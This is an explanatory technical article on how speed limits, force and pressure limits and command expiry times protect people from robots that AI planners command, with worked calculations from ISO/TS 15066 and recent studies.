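# Speed limits, force limits and expiry times for robot commands issued by AI planners

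## How an AI planner's command reaches a motor

Most robots repeat preprogrammed motions or follow a person at a remote control, but a growing number take their commands from an AI model called a planner. The planner receives camera images and an instruction, decides what the robot should do, and issues commands as steps in words, a route, or joint motions. Planners make mistakes, and they can be so slow that the scene has changed by the time the robot acts. Engineers therefore limit the speed and force a command can produce and set an expiry time after which the robot may not execute it. These limits have to hold even when the planner is wrong, and whether they do depends on where they are applied between the camera and the motor.

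### From camera image to motor current

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models released on 30 July 2026, shows how current systems divide the work. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot that receives a spoken-style request to put a watering can into a bin on a low shelf. For tasks with many steps, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 breaks the request down and follows progress on video. This model outputs text, which cannot move a joint, so it calls a vision-language-action model (VLA) that developers have registered as a tool (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). A VLA takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motions directly. Both models count as planners, but they run at very different rates.

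The language-model planner at the top is slow because every answer requires a pass through a large model. In the two-level systems analysed in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), each instruction therefore stays in force while the VLA acts on it many times. The robotics company Sharpa (2026) says its language-model layer runs about once a second, and the slow planner in *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) runs once every 1.6 seconds. Smaller models can run faster. Figure's *Helix*, a humanoid system from 2025, ran its onboard vision-language model seven to nine times a second.

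Vision-language-action models (VLAs) typically produce an output several times a second. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports that four VLAs took 117 to 396 milliseconds (ms) per output on a graphics processor in a nearby server, or 2.5 to 8.5 outputs a second. The same models took between 304 ms and 2.6 seconds per output on a low-power computer of the kind robots carry.

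The controller sits below the VLA and is the computer next to the robot that turns commands into motor signals. It compares the joints' positions with their targets hundreds to a thousand times a second so that it can correct errors before they grow. The controller sends its signal to the drive, the electronics that supply current to a motor and can limit or cut off that current. The current produces torque, which moves the joint.

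Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes one robot that uses all these rates. "System 2" reasons slowly about goals, "System 1" sets joint targets 200 times a second, and "System 0" sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. System 0 does the controller's job, but it is a neural network with 10 million parameters. Figure trained it in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. So the controller, as well as the planner, can be learned software.

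A command picks up delay at every stage. *PhyAI* (2026) writes the total as a sum of five terms:

delay = observing + transfer + queueing + inference + actuation

Inference is the model's own computing time. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports measurements for several of these stages on one robot: 17.7 ms between the actual exposure and the camera's time stamp, 32.8 ms until the image reached the computer, 61.6 ms for the model, and 15.3 ms from the command to visible motion. The model accounts for slightly less than half of the total of about 127 ms. A very small model accounts for an even smaller share. In *Catch Me If You Can*, a fast correction network took 2 ms of a 71 ms path, while the camera took 62 ms. The command age, which is what matters for expiry, is the time from the capture of the observation behind a command to the moment the command takes effect, so timing the model alone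 understates it.

### Action chunks

A VLA that produces output four times a second cannot supply a new target every 20 ms. The model therefore usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future motions that the robot executes one step at a time. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the technique began with a system called ACT and is now standard for VLAs that handle objects, though most VLAs for navigation still predict one step at a time.

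The chunk size is the number of steps the model predicts, and the execution horizon is the number the robot executes before it switches to a newer chunk. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), the model predicts ten steps, the robot executes five, and the next chunk replaces the remaining five. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) used chunks of 50 steps at 20 ms each, so each chunk covered one second of motion.

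Besides filling the gaps, chunks keep a motion consistent from step to step and reduce the build-up of small errors. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* that lengthening a chunk from 50 steps to 250 increases the model's total computing time by only 11 per cent on a data-centre processor. But chunks make the robot less responsive, because new camera images cannot change the steps in a chunk that is already playing unless another part of the system intervenes.

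When a chunk runs out, the robot needs another, and there are two ways to arrange this. In synchronous operation the robot stops and waits. If it executes S steps of length Δt and then waits a time L for the next answer, it achieves

steps per second ≈ S / (L + S·Δt)

*vla.cpp* (2026) reports tests of this arrangement on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with 25 steps per chunk at 20 steps a second. The round trip took from 111 ms to 3.65 seconds, depending on the software that ran the model, and the effective rate fell from 17.7 to 5.0 steps a second as the round trip got longer.

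In asynchronous operation, the robot requests the next chunk while it is still playing the current one. This removes the pauses, but the arm keeps moving while the model computes, so the new chunk is based on an outdated image. Successive chunks can also follow incompatible paths. Black and colleagues give an example in which the old chunk leads over an obstacle and the new one leads under it, so a robot that simply switches between them makes a violent jump.

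### Where the model runs

Many laboratories run the VLA on a separate server, mainly because it has more computing power. *FASTER* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which a policy server computes the motions and a client on the robot controls the motors. Jiang and colleagues estimated that π0, a VLA with 2.7 billion parameters, would take 52.6 ms per answer on a Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to ride on a robot. On a B100 data-centre processor it would take 3.2 ms, or 8.4 ms including a good wireless link. A model of 16.7 billion parameters would produce about two answers a second on the Thor and about 40 on the B100.

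These calculated figures assume ideal software. The one real implementation that Jiang and colleagues compared with their calculations reached 73 to 83 per cent of the predicted speed. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports measurements that also favour a server, with latency up to three times lower than on an onboard computer, including the wireless link. It adds that onboard inference can shorten a robot's operating time by up to 45 per cent, and that one server can serve several robots.

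Distance can cancel a remote server's advantage. Jung and colleagues favour onboard or nearby hardware because a remote server adds a round trip to a time budget that is already too small. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the onboard computer does better once the link is a slow mobile network or the data centre is far away. A network can also drop out, and Google DeepMind offers a version of its VLA that runs on the robot for that case. In all these arrangements the controller stays beside the motors, because it has only one to a few milliseconds for each cycle, less than most wireless links need to carry a message one way.

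### An example robot

Consider an imaginary arm that works on a bench near a person, with these properties:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Mass of the moving parts | 26 kg |
| Payload | 2 kg |
| Full speed of the tool | 1.0 m/s |
| Reaction time before braking starts | 0.1 s |
| Stopping time from full speed | 0.3 s |
| Command rate | 50 steps per second |
| Chunk size | 50 steps |
| Latency of the VLA on a remote server | 273 ms |
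| Distance from the tool to the person | 1.2 m |

Jiang and colleagues calculated this latency for a robot that reaches a B100 over a 4G mobile network and a slow connection to a distant data centre. Computing takes about 3 ms, so a faster processor would make almost no difference. The round trip to the data centre takes 200 ms, the mobile link another 50 ms, and sending the images most of the rest. The total is somewhat slow for a server but not for robots in general. The fastest of the four models that Jung and colleagues timed on the low-power onboard computer took 304 ms.

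At full speed the tool moves 20 mm per step and a metre during one chunk, so a single chunk from the VLA can carry it most of the way to the person. The arm waits 273 ms for each chunk to arrive, and the tool covers 27 cm in that time if it keeps moving. If the arm stopped after every chunk to wait for the next, it would stand still for about a fifth of the time, so it requests each new chunk early and keeps executing the old one while it waits. By the time the new chunk arrives, the time for its first 13 steps has already passed.

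### Three bounds on a command

The envelope is the range of speeds, forces and positions that a robot must stay within, whatever command it receives. The freshness window is the maximum age of a command that the robot may still execute. A route is valid as long as the conditions in the robot's surroundings that made the planned path safe still hold while the robot follows it.

A command can respect any two of these and break the third. Suppose that a chunk reaches the example arm on time and the path is clear, but two successive target positions are 30 mm apart. The arm has 20 ms to move between them, which requires a speed of 1.5 m/s. The command breaks the envelope's speed limit even though it specifies only positions.

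Now suppose the positions are a harmless 10 mm apart and the path is still clear, but a network fault has delayed the chunk by two seconds. Any freshness window shorter than that rules the command out, even though the motion would have done no damage. Neither the clock, which measures only age, nor the old image can show whether the path is still clear.

A command can be recent enough and within the speed limit but still send the arm along a blocked path. Suppose a person sets a crate down in the arm's path 0.2 seconds after the camera takes its image. The chunk of commands planned from that image arrives after the usual 273 ms, well within an expiry window of, say, half a second, and its steps are 10 mm apart, which is within the speed limit. The arm hits the crate because the commands pass both checks but were planned before the crate was there.

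The bounds also require different information. A controller can check a fixed speed limit using the command and the robot's own joint sensors. It needs a trustworthy time stamp on the observation to check freshness. Checking that the route is still valid is hardest, because the controller needs a new reading of the surroundings from a sensor that does not share the planner's delay.

### Safety-rated parts and ordinary software

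The parts that apply these bounds can fail. A part is safety-rated if it has been designed and assessed to a functional-safety standard that limits its rate of dangerous failure. A dangerous failure leaves a person without protection when they need it, for example because a stop signal never arrives. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the control systems of machines, sorts protective functions into performance levels. At level d, one of the stricter levels, the average probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour. Designers commonly meet this limit with two channels that check each other and a circuit that cuts the power when they disagree.

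Ordinary software may work very well, but nobody has established such a bound on its dangerous failures. The evidence for VLAs comes instead from task trials. *Acting While Understanding* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that its modified VLA succeeded in 93.3 per cent of 60 trials on real robots, with ten trials for each of six tasks. Most failures in such tests are harmless, such as a dropped cube or an unopened drawer, but 60 trials are too few to show whether dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence for this reason, and warns against treating task success as proof of safety. Speed does not make a part safety-rated either, so even a neural network that commands the motors 1,000 times a second is ordinary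 software until someone has bounded its dangerous failures.

Planners can still behave cautiously. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. This caution is useful because the other protections have to act less often, but it can't replace them. When the same model had to identify when an event occurred in a video, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average, and the example arm can travel almost a metre in that time. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model in safety-critical applications, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. For the onboard VLA, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends layers of protection: a reasoning model to judge whether a task is safe, low-level controllers to avoid collisions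 and regulate force, and functional safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

Black and colleagues tested a method that averages overlapping chunks, with 100 or 200 ms of added latency. The arms oscillated so strongly that the robot's protective stop, which is part of a lower layer, ended the run.

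## Setting a speed limit from the distance to people

An arm's safe speed depends on its distance from the nearest person. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops early enough to be at rest before a person can reach it. The sensors that watch for people usually sit outside the robot, as Marvel and Norcross (2016) describe in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. Several times a second, a computer calculates the distance the arm needs at its current speed and compares it with the measured distance to the person. If the measured distance is too short, the arm slows down. The planner has no part in this calculation, so the limit applies even when the planner issues a mistaken command.

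### The protective separation distance

The room the arm needs is the protective separation distance. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has since absorbed that specification, as Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula:

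S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is the distance the person can cover while the robot reacts and brakes to a stop. Sr is the distance the robot travels before it starts to brake, and Ss is the distance it travels while braking. C, the reach allowance or intrusion distance, is how far a hand or arm can get past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

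The example arm stops from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 s, a deceleration of 3.3 m/s². At the same deceleration, it stops from a quarter of full speed in 0.075 s. If it brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed. The example assumes that the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s and that the two position uncertainties total 0.10 m.

| Term | At 1.0 m/s | At 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
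| Sh, the person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.075) = 0.28 m |
| Sr, the robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
| Ss, the robot's travel while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | ½ × 0.25 × 0.075 = 0.009 m |
| Zd + Zr, the position uncertainties | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total, to which C must be added | 0.99 m | 0.41 m |

When the arm moves at full speed, the person's travel makes up almost two thirds of the total. It shrinks more slowly than the robot's travel when the arm slows down, because the person keeps walking throughout the reaction time.

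C depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, a row of beams that detects objects crossing it, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the rule C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain can detect. A curtain that detects objects as small as 40 mm adds 208 mm. With that allowance, the example arm needs 1.20 m of separation at full speed, which is exactly how far away the person is, and 0.62 m at quarter speed.

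The walking speed is a convention from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective sensors. The standard assumes 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) states that a system that does not measure the person's speed must assume 1.6 m/s at distances above half a metre and 2.0 m/s below. If the example arm's sensor needed no reach allowance, the arm's required distance at quarter speed would be 0.41 m. Because that is below half a metre, the higher speed would apply and raise the distance to 0.48 m.

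Assuming a lower speed shortens the distance without any change to the robot or the sensor. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With the paper's other values and steady braking, the formula gives 0.35 m, a third less than the 0.53 m it would give at 1.6 m/s.

### From a distance to the highest permitted speed

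In operation the question usually runs the other way: the sensor supplies a distance, and the control system needs the highest speed that is safe there. Since the braking distance grows with the square of the speed, this means solving a quadratic equation. Parma and colleagues give the solution, which in slightly different notation is

v = √(h² + (aT)² + 2a(D − M)) − aT − h

Here h is the person's speed, a is the robot's deceleration, T is the reaction time and D is the measured distance. M is the sum of C, Zd and Zr, which is 0.31 m for the example arm with the 40 mm sensor.

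| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1.20 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.76 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.21 m/s |
| 0.47 m or less | 0 |

At 0.47 m the arm must stand still, because the reach allowance, the uncertainties and the person's travel during the reaction time add up to the whole distance. Walter, Bexten and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* that the rule does not prevent someone from walking into a stationary arm.

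The controller can apply the limit by stretching the planner's motion in time. If the person is 0.80 m away, a 20 mm step takes 40 ms, and a chunk planned for one second takes two seconds. The arm follows the same path but executes the later steps when they are older, which matters for the expiry time.

The limit applies to every part of the arm that could hit the person, including the elbow. Bricher and Müller enclose the whole robot in a box that changes with its pose and measure the distance from the box to the person. If the robot can also walk or drive towards the person, that movement adds to the closing speed.

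### What a slow sensor costs

The reaction time appears in both Sh and Sr because the person and the robot both keep moving until braking starts. At full speed, the example arm and the person approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so every additional 0.1 s of delay adds 26 cm to the required separation but doesn't change the braking distance Ss. The arm's reaction time of 0.1 s therefore has to include every delay from the sensor to the brakes.

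This calculation needs the sensor's longest delay, not its average. If a person appears just after the camera has taken an image, the system has to finish processing that image before it can start on one that shows the person. Bricher and Müller tested each of their detection methods for five minutes while the robot's controller repeatedly flashed a lamp. The longest delays occurred when the lamp flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice.

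In *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm*, Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023) used a laser scanner that took about 0.2 s per scan, and processing took another 0.2 s. This 0.4 s delay accounts for 1.44 m, almost half, of the 2.97 m separation distance they calculated for a robot moving at 2 m/s.

By the same arithmetic, the example's planner is too slow to serve as the person detector when the arm moves at full speed. Its answers take 273 ms to arrive, and the arm then needs another 0.1 s to react. The separation distance rises from 1.20 m to 1.91 m, not counting the wait for a new image. With the person 1.2 m away, the arm could move at only 0.33 m/s, a third of the speed allowed by a nearby sensor with its own short path to the brakes.

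### Fixed zones and continuously adjusted speed

Many robot cells use zones of fixed size. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) studies cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the inner field and runs at full speed when both fields are clear. When someone is between the two boundaries, the robot's speed increases linearly with their distance from it.

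The inner field has to be large enough for the robot's top speed. For the example arm that means a radius of 1.20 m, so the arm stops when a person leans in to 1.10 m, although the formula would still permit 0.88 m/s. Continuous adjustment would let the arm keep moving at that speed, but it needs a sensor that measures distance reliably. A fixed field needs only a sensor that reliably detects whether someone is inside, and it is also easier to check. Bajrami and colleagues prefer the straight-line rule partly because a safety assessor can follow it during acceptance testing.

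Zones with only a few speed steps are simpler still, but each reduction in speed has to start far enough from the person. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a humanoid whose language model receives its safety rules as text, including one that caps speed at 30 per cent when a person is closer than 1.0 m. On the example arm, this rule would permit full speed at 1.05 m, where the formula permits only 0.82 m/s. The reduction would have to start at 1.20 m, the distance required for full speed.

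In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared several rules using data from a working factory. Two robot arms soldered cables on an electric-motor production line for just over five hours without a fence. A neural network searched the readings of a 3D laser sensor for obstacles. The arms stopped if the network found something in their working area and slowed to 70 per cent of normal speed if it found something only in a zone extending 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table.

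For the comparison, the team recorded the production of ten motors with workers present and replayed the recordings under different rules:

| Rule | Increase in production time |
|---|---|
| Stop if anything comes within 0.2 m of the table | 23% |
| Stop zones that grow and shrink with the speed of each arm segment | 11% |
| Learned monitor with a stop zone and a slow zone | 9% |

Lost time is measured against a robot that never slows for anyone. The variable zones, which follow the separation formula, lost half as much time as the fixed stop. The learned monitor lost slightly less, but it did not have to keep the arms from touching people in the slow zone, where the team relied on contact limits instead. Every rule was tested on the same recorded movements, so the comparison is fair, but a replay cannot show how workers would have behaved around a robot that stopped more or less often.

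Fixed zones can also be improved without changing the robot's controller. A large field allows a high speed, but passers-by often trigger stops. Shrinking the field avoids those stops but requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. Reducing the example arm's field from 1.20 m to 1.00 m would lower its top speed by about a quarter, which is worthwhile only if it prevents enough stops. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts, replayed those paths against fields of different sizes, and counted the stops each field would have caused.

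The team reduced the safety distance in one cell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9 per cent across two cells, but the sample is small and the team regards the figures as indicative. It found no other companies willing to take part, and the two that did were reluctant to alter a safety design that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

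### Safety scanners and learned person detection

A safety-rated laser scanner has a known reaction time, but it cannot tell a person from a trolley. Learned person-detection models can, and some can also tell a hand from a head. This lets the robot avoid unnecessary slowdowns that the scanner would cause. But a model can miss a person, which leaves the formula without a distance for calculating the speed limit.

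Bricher and Müller tested four learned methods of detecting people with a depth camera, using a KUKA arm that tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it. The longest delays ranged from 305 to 812 ms, during which a person walks 0.49 to 1.30 m. When someone came too close, the arm slowed to a speed low enough for contact. With the methods that recognised body parts, that speed could depend on the nearest part, from 50 mm/s near the head to 200 mm/s near a thigh.

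An arm that always moved at the slowest of these speeds took 35.1 s to complete the task. With a safety laser scanner, which let it speed up when nobody was near, it took 27.0 s. The best learned method took 22.8 s. That method was the slowest to react, at 812 ms, but it located people more accurately than the others and worked better when something partly hid them.

The saving of 15 per cent over the scanner is probably too high. The calculation allows only 5 mm for the robot's travel before it reacts, based on the 3 ms needed to read its joint positions. But the formula counts the robot's travel during the whole reaction time, and at 1.6 m/s it would travel another 1.3 m during a delay of 812 ms. The test also involved only one person and one task, and one of the four methods did not detect the person in certain poses. Bricher and Müller present the system as a feasibility study and say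 that it still needs safety certification.

Hands are a particular problem because they are small and usually the first part of a person to get near the robot. In 12 checks with a slow-moving robot, Podgorelec and colleagues found that the final distance to the person was too short in three. In two of these, the person was reaching in with their hands, which the system detected too late or not at all. Their scanner used no learned detection, so this weakness is not limited to neural networks.

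Classifying something as not a person carries a similar risk. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose identifying driverless vehicles with a thermal camera and dropping the Sh term for them. On the example arm, this would cut the distance at full speed from 1.20 m to 0.56 m. Mistaking a warm vehicle for a person only slows the robot unnecessarily, but mistaking a person for a vehicle removes Sh, the largest term, when it is needed. One of the two cameras they tested could not reliably distinguish a person from the background beyond 2 m.

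Parma and colleagues report that certified systems for tracking people have begun to reach the market since a 2022 specification for vision-based protective devices, so a certified scanner is no longer the only alternative to an uncertified camera. Ordinary depth cameras are not certified. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* notes that its RealSense D435 is not safety-rated, and Bricher and Müller used a closely related model.

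An uncertified detector can still help if its errors cannot raise the speed limit. Bajrami and colleagues used their camera only to recommend a field size, which a safety engineer then reviewed. A detector could also lower the speed below the scanner's limit. In both cases, the scanner's protection still applies if the detector misses a person.

### Do worst-case assumptions make robots too slow?

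Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey in which 75 per cent of German system integrators, who install robots, said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. The formula assumes that a person walks straight at the arm until it has stopped, but people near robots often stand still, turn away or walk past.

Parma and colleagues measured how much the speed limit slows a robot, using a simulated UR10e arm and recorded human movements. With the standard speed formula, the arm averaged 15 per cent of its programmed speed and completed 41 laps of its task in a little over four hours. Their own controller estimates the person's acceleration and predicts how close the person and the arm would get during a stop. With this controller, the arm averaged 81 per cent of its programmed speed and completed 789 laps.

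Part of that gain came from the new controller being able to move around the person, while the standard one had to stay on its path. The new controller also reached only 93 per cent of its target points. In a test on a real arm, the robot was sometimes closer than the minimum distance and still moving towards the person, because it could not reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger safety margin for such cases, which would slow the robot somewhat.

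How much production time the standard formula adds also depends on how often people come near the robot. In the factory that Kim and colleagues studied, where a worker had to load or remove parts every 12 to 15 minutes, zones based on the formula added only 11 per cent. A robot that shares a bench with someone all day will lose much more production time.

People can move faster than the assumed speeds. Walter and colleagues note that a person's arm can briefly exceed 2 m/s, so a system that measures actual speeds may sometimes require more distance than the standard figure. Podgorelec and colleagues do not guarantee safe operation when a person moves faster than 1.6 m/s. Lowering the assumed speed because most people are slower would remove protection from people who move faster.

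The robot's terms in the formula leave more room for improvement. Manufacturers tend to publish cautious braking figures, and Podgorelec and colleagues used a stopping time for a 25 kg load although their robot was carrying only 0.5 kg. Measuring the actual stopping time under the intended load would shorten the required distance without any new assumptions about people. A faster sensor would also shorten it. Halving the example arm's reaction time to 0.05 s raises its permitted speed at 1.0 m from 0.76 to 0.91 m/s.

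Even then, the arm would have to stop when the person came within 0.39 m, and much of the work at a shared bench happens closer than that. To keep moving at those distances, the arm has to be slow and gentle enough for contact to be acceptable.

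## Setting force and pressure limits for contact with people

Under power and force limiting, a robot may touch people as long as the force and pressure on the body stay below the thresholds in ISO/TS 15066. ISO 10218-2:2025 adopted these thresholds unchanged. The contact may be accidental or required by the task, as *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains. Planners usually command positions rather than forces, so engineers have to convert each force threshold into a speed limit that keeps the force of a collision below it.

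### From a force limit to a speed limit

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the conversion from a simple model of a collision. A robot of mass mR moves at speed v towards a stationary body part of mass mH. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the skin and flesh. Both masses are effective masses, which measure how strongly the robot or body part resists acceleration at the point and in the direction of contact. A hand that can swing away has a much smaller effective mass than the whole person.

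On impact the spring shortens, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when the spring is shortest, which happens when both masses move at the same speed. Since the total momentum stays constant, that shared speed is

u = v × mR / (mR + mH)

At that moment the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact. The difference is

½ mR v² − ½ (mR + mH) u² = ½ μ v², where μ = mR mH / (mR + mH)

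The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. The missing energy is in the spring, which stores F²/2k when it presses with force F. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed for a permitted force F:

v = F / √(kμ)

The specification derives the same formula by assuming that the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

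A body part with a table or wall behind it cannot move away from the robot. Its mass in the formula is therefore infinite, so μ equals the robot's effective mass, and all of the robot's kinetic energy goes into the tissue.

### Where the thresholds come from

The thresholds come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 body sites of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. They also draw on older German recommendations on forces with a low risk of minor injury. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that the specification uses the 75th percentile of such measurements, the value at which three quarters of participants have already begun to feel pain.

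The Mainz study measured only slow pressure. The specification doubles the permitted force for contact of up to half a second, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. The doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead or face.

Han and colleagues tested the limits for brief contact by swinging a 13 kg pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men. They raised the speed until each man reported pain, and took the 75th percentile of the results:

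| Body part | Limit for brief contact | Pain onset, rounded surface | Pain onset, narrow edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 300 N | 272 N | 168 N |
| Thigh | 440 N | 311 N | 255 N |

Pain began below the limit in every case, but the only visible injuries were two patches of reddened skin. Behrens and colleagues, whose results Han and colleagues cite for comparison, strapped the limb in place and struck a smaller area, and found that pain began at even lower forces, 115 N for the upper arm and 204 N for the thigh. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also places the specification's force limits above the onset of pain but below the most pain participants could bear. So a robot that keeps to the limits can still hurt someone, although a blunt impact is unlikely to injure them.

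### What the formula permits for the example arm

The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. For the example arm, that is 26/2 + 2 = 15 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N for a hand. The limit doubles to 280 N for brief contact.

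If the hand is free to move, the reduced mass is 0.58 kg, and the permitted speed is

280 / √(75,000 × 0.58) ≈ 1.35 m/s

This is above the arm's full speed of 1.0 m/s, which would produce an impact force of 208 N. The hand picks up 96 per cent of the arm's speed, and only 4 per cent of the arm's energy goes into the tissue.

If the hand is clamped against the bench, the full 15 kg counts and the lower limit applies:

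140 / √(75,000 × 15) ≈ 0.13 m/s

The same calculation for other body parts gives these speeds:

| Body part | Free to move, brief contact | Clamped, sustained contact |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Forearm | 1.20 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Thigh | 0.56 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Chest | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Face | 0.13 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

The chest is softer than the hand, but the robot's permitted speed in a free collision is lower for the chest, which has an effective mass of 40 kg and moves away slowly. The permitted speeds for the face may not be usable. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) interprets the specification as forbidding any contact with the head, and its robot stops when it gets close to a person's head.

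These are all relative speeds, so a person's hand reaching out at 2.0 m/s exceeds the 1.35 m/s limit even if the robot arm is stationary. Designers usually leave this case out. For example, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) assume in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that people do not actively move into a painful collision.

The contact limit can apply where the distance rule would stop the arm. As a person approaches, the distance rule slows the arm to 0.13 m/s at a separation of 0.55 m. The arm can then continue at that speed instead of stopping at 0.47 m, provided it cannot reach the person's face.

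### Is any contact below 0.25 m/s safe?

Thumm and colleagues describe a reduced-speed mode in the final draft of ISO 10218-2 that treats any contact as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s. They object that heavy robots exceed the force thresholds at this speed and that the rule only works for blunt shapes.

At 0.25 m/s, the example arm would hit a clamped hand with 265 N. This is just below the limit for brief contact but almost twice the limit for sustained contact, so the arm complies only if it stops pressing quickly enough. By the formula, a robot with an effective mass above about 17 kg would exceed even the brief limit at the same speed.

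### Why the speed must be low before contact

The controller has to limit the robot's speed before contact, because the force of a collision peaks too early for the robot to detect it and stop in time. In the spring model, the peak comes after (π/2)√(μ/k), which for the example arm is 4 ms with a free hand and 22 ms with a clamped one. Han and colleagues measured average times to peak force of 28 to 41 ms on upper arms and thighs. The collision response that Thumm and colleagues used takes up to 100 ms, the same as the example arm's reaction time, and the planner is slower still.

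The formula leaves out the motors, so a low speed does not limit how hard they can push after contact begins. At 0.13 m/s, the example arm moves another 13 mm during its reaction time of 0.1 s. If that movement compressed a clamped hand by 13 mm, the force would reach almost 1,000 N at the model's stiffness, provided the motors could supply it.

Even a light robot arm designed to work near people can exert a large force in a collision. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) drove one such arm, the KUKA iiwa, into a fixed sensor with all its collision stops switched off. The force exceeded 500 N even at low speeds. A robot therefore needs a speed limit before contact, and a force limit and a fast stop afterwards.

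### Predicted and measured forces

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tested the formula on four commercial robots. They calculated the speed at which each robot should hit a clamped hand with 280 N, then ran it at that speed into a measuring device with the stiffness of a hand. They did this at one point near the robot's base and another farther out.

| Robot | Calculated speed | Force near the base | Force farther out |
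|---|---|---|---|
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |
| KUKA iiwa | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| Franka Emika, more detailed mass estimate | 0.55 m/s | 413 N | 347 N |

In two cases the measured force was more than 100 N above the prediction. If force falls in proportion to speed, the TM5 would still reach about 380 N at 0.25 m/s, well above the limit for brief contact with a hand. For a clamped back, the formula overestimated the force. At speeds for which it predicted 420 N, the robots produced between 147 and 311 N. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that engineers should rely on measured forces rather than the formula for impacts on a clamped hand.

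Svarny and colleagues made 2,250 collision measurements on three robots. One was a UR10e without a payload. The specification's rule gives it the same effective mass as the example arm, so the formula gives the same speeds for a clamped hand, 0.13 m/s for the sustained limit and 0.26 m/s for the brief one.

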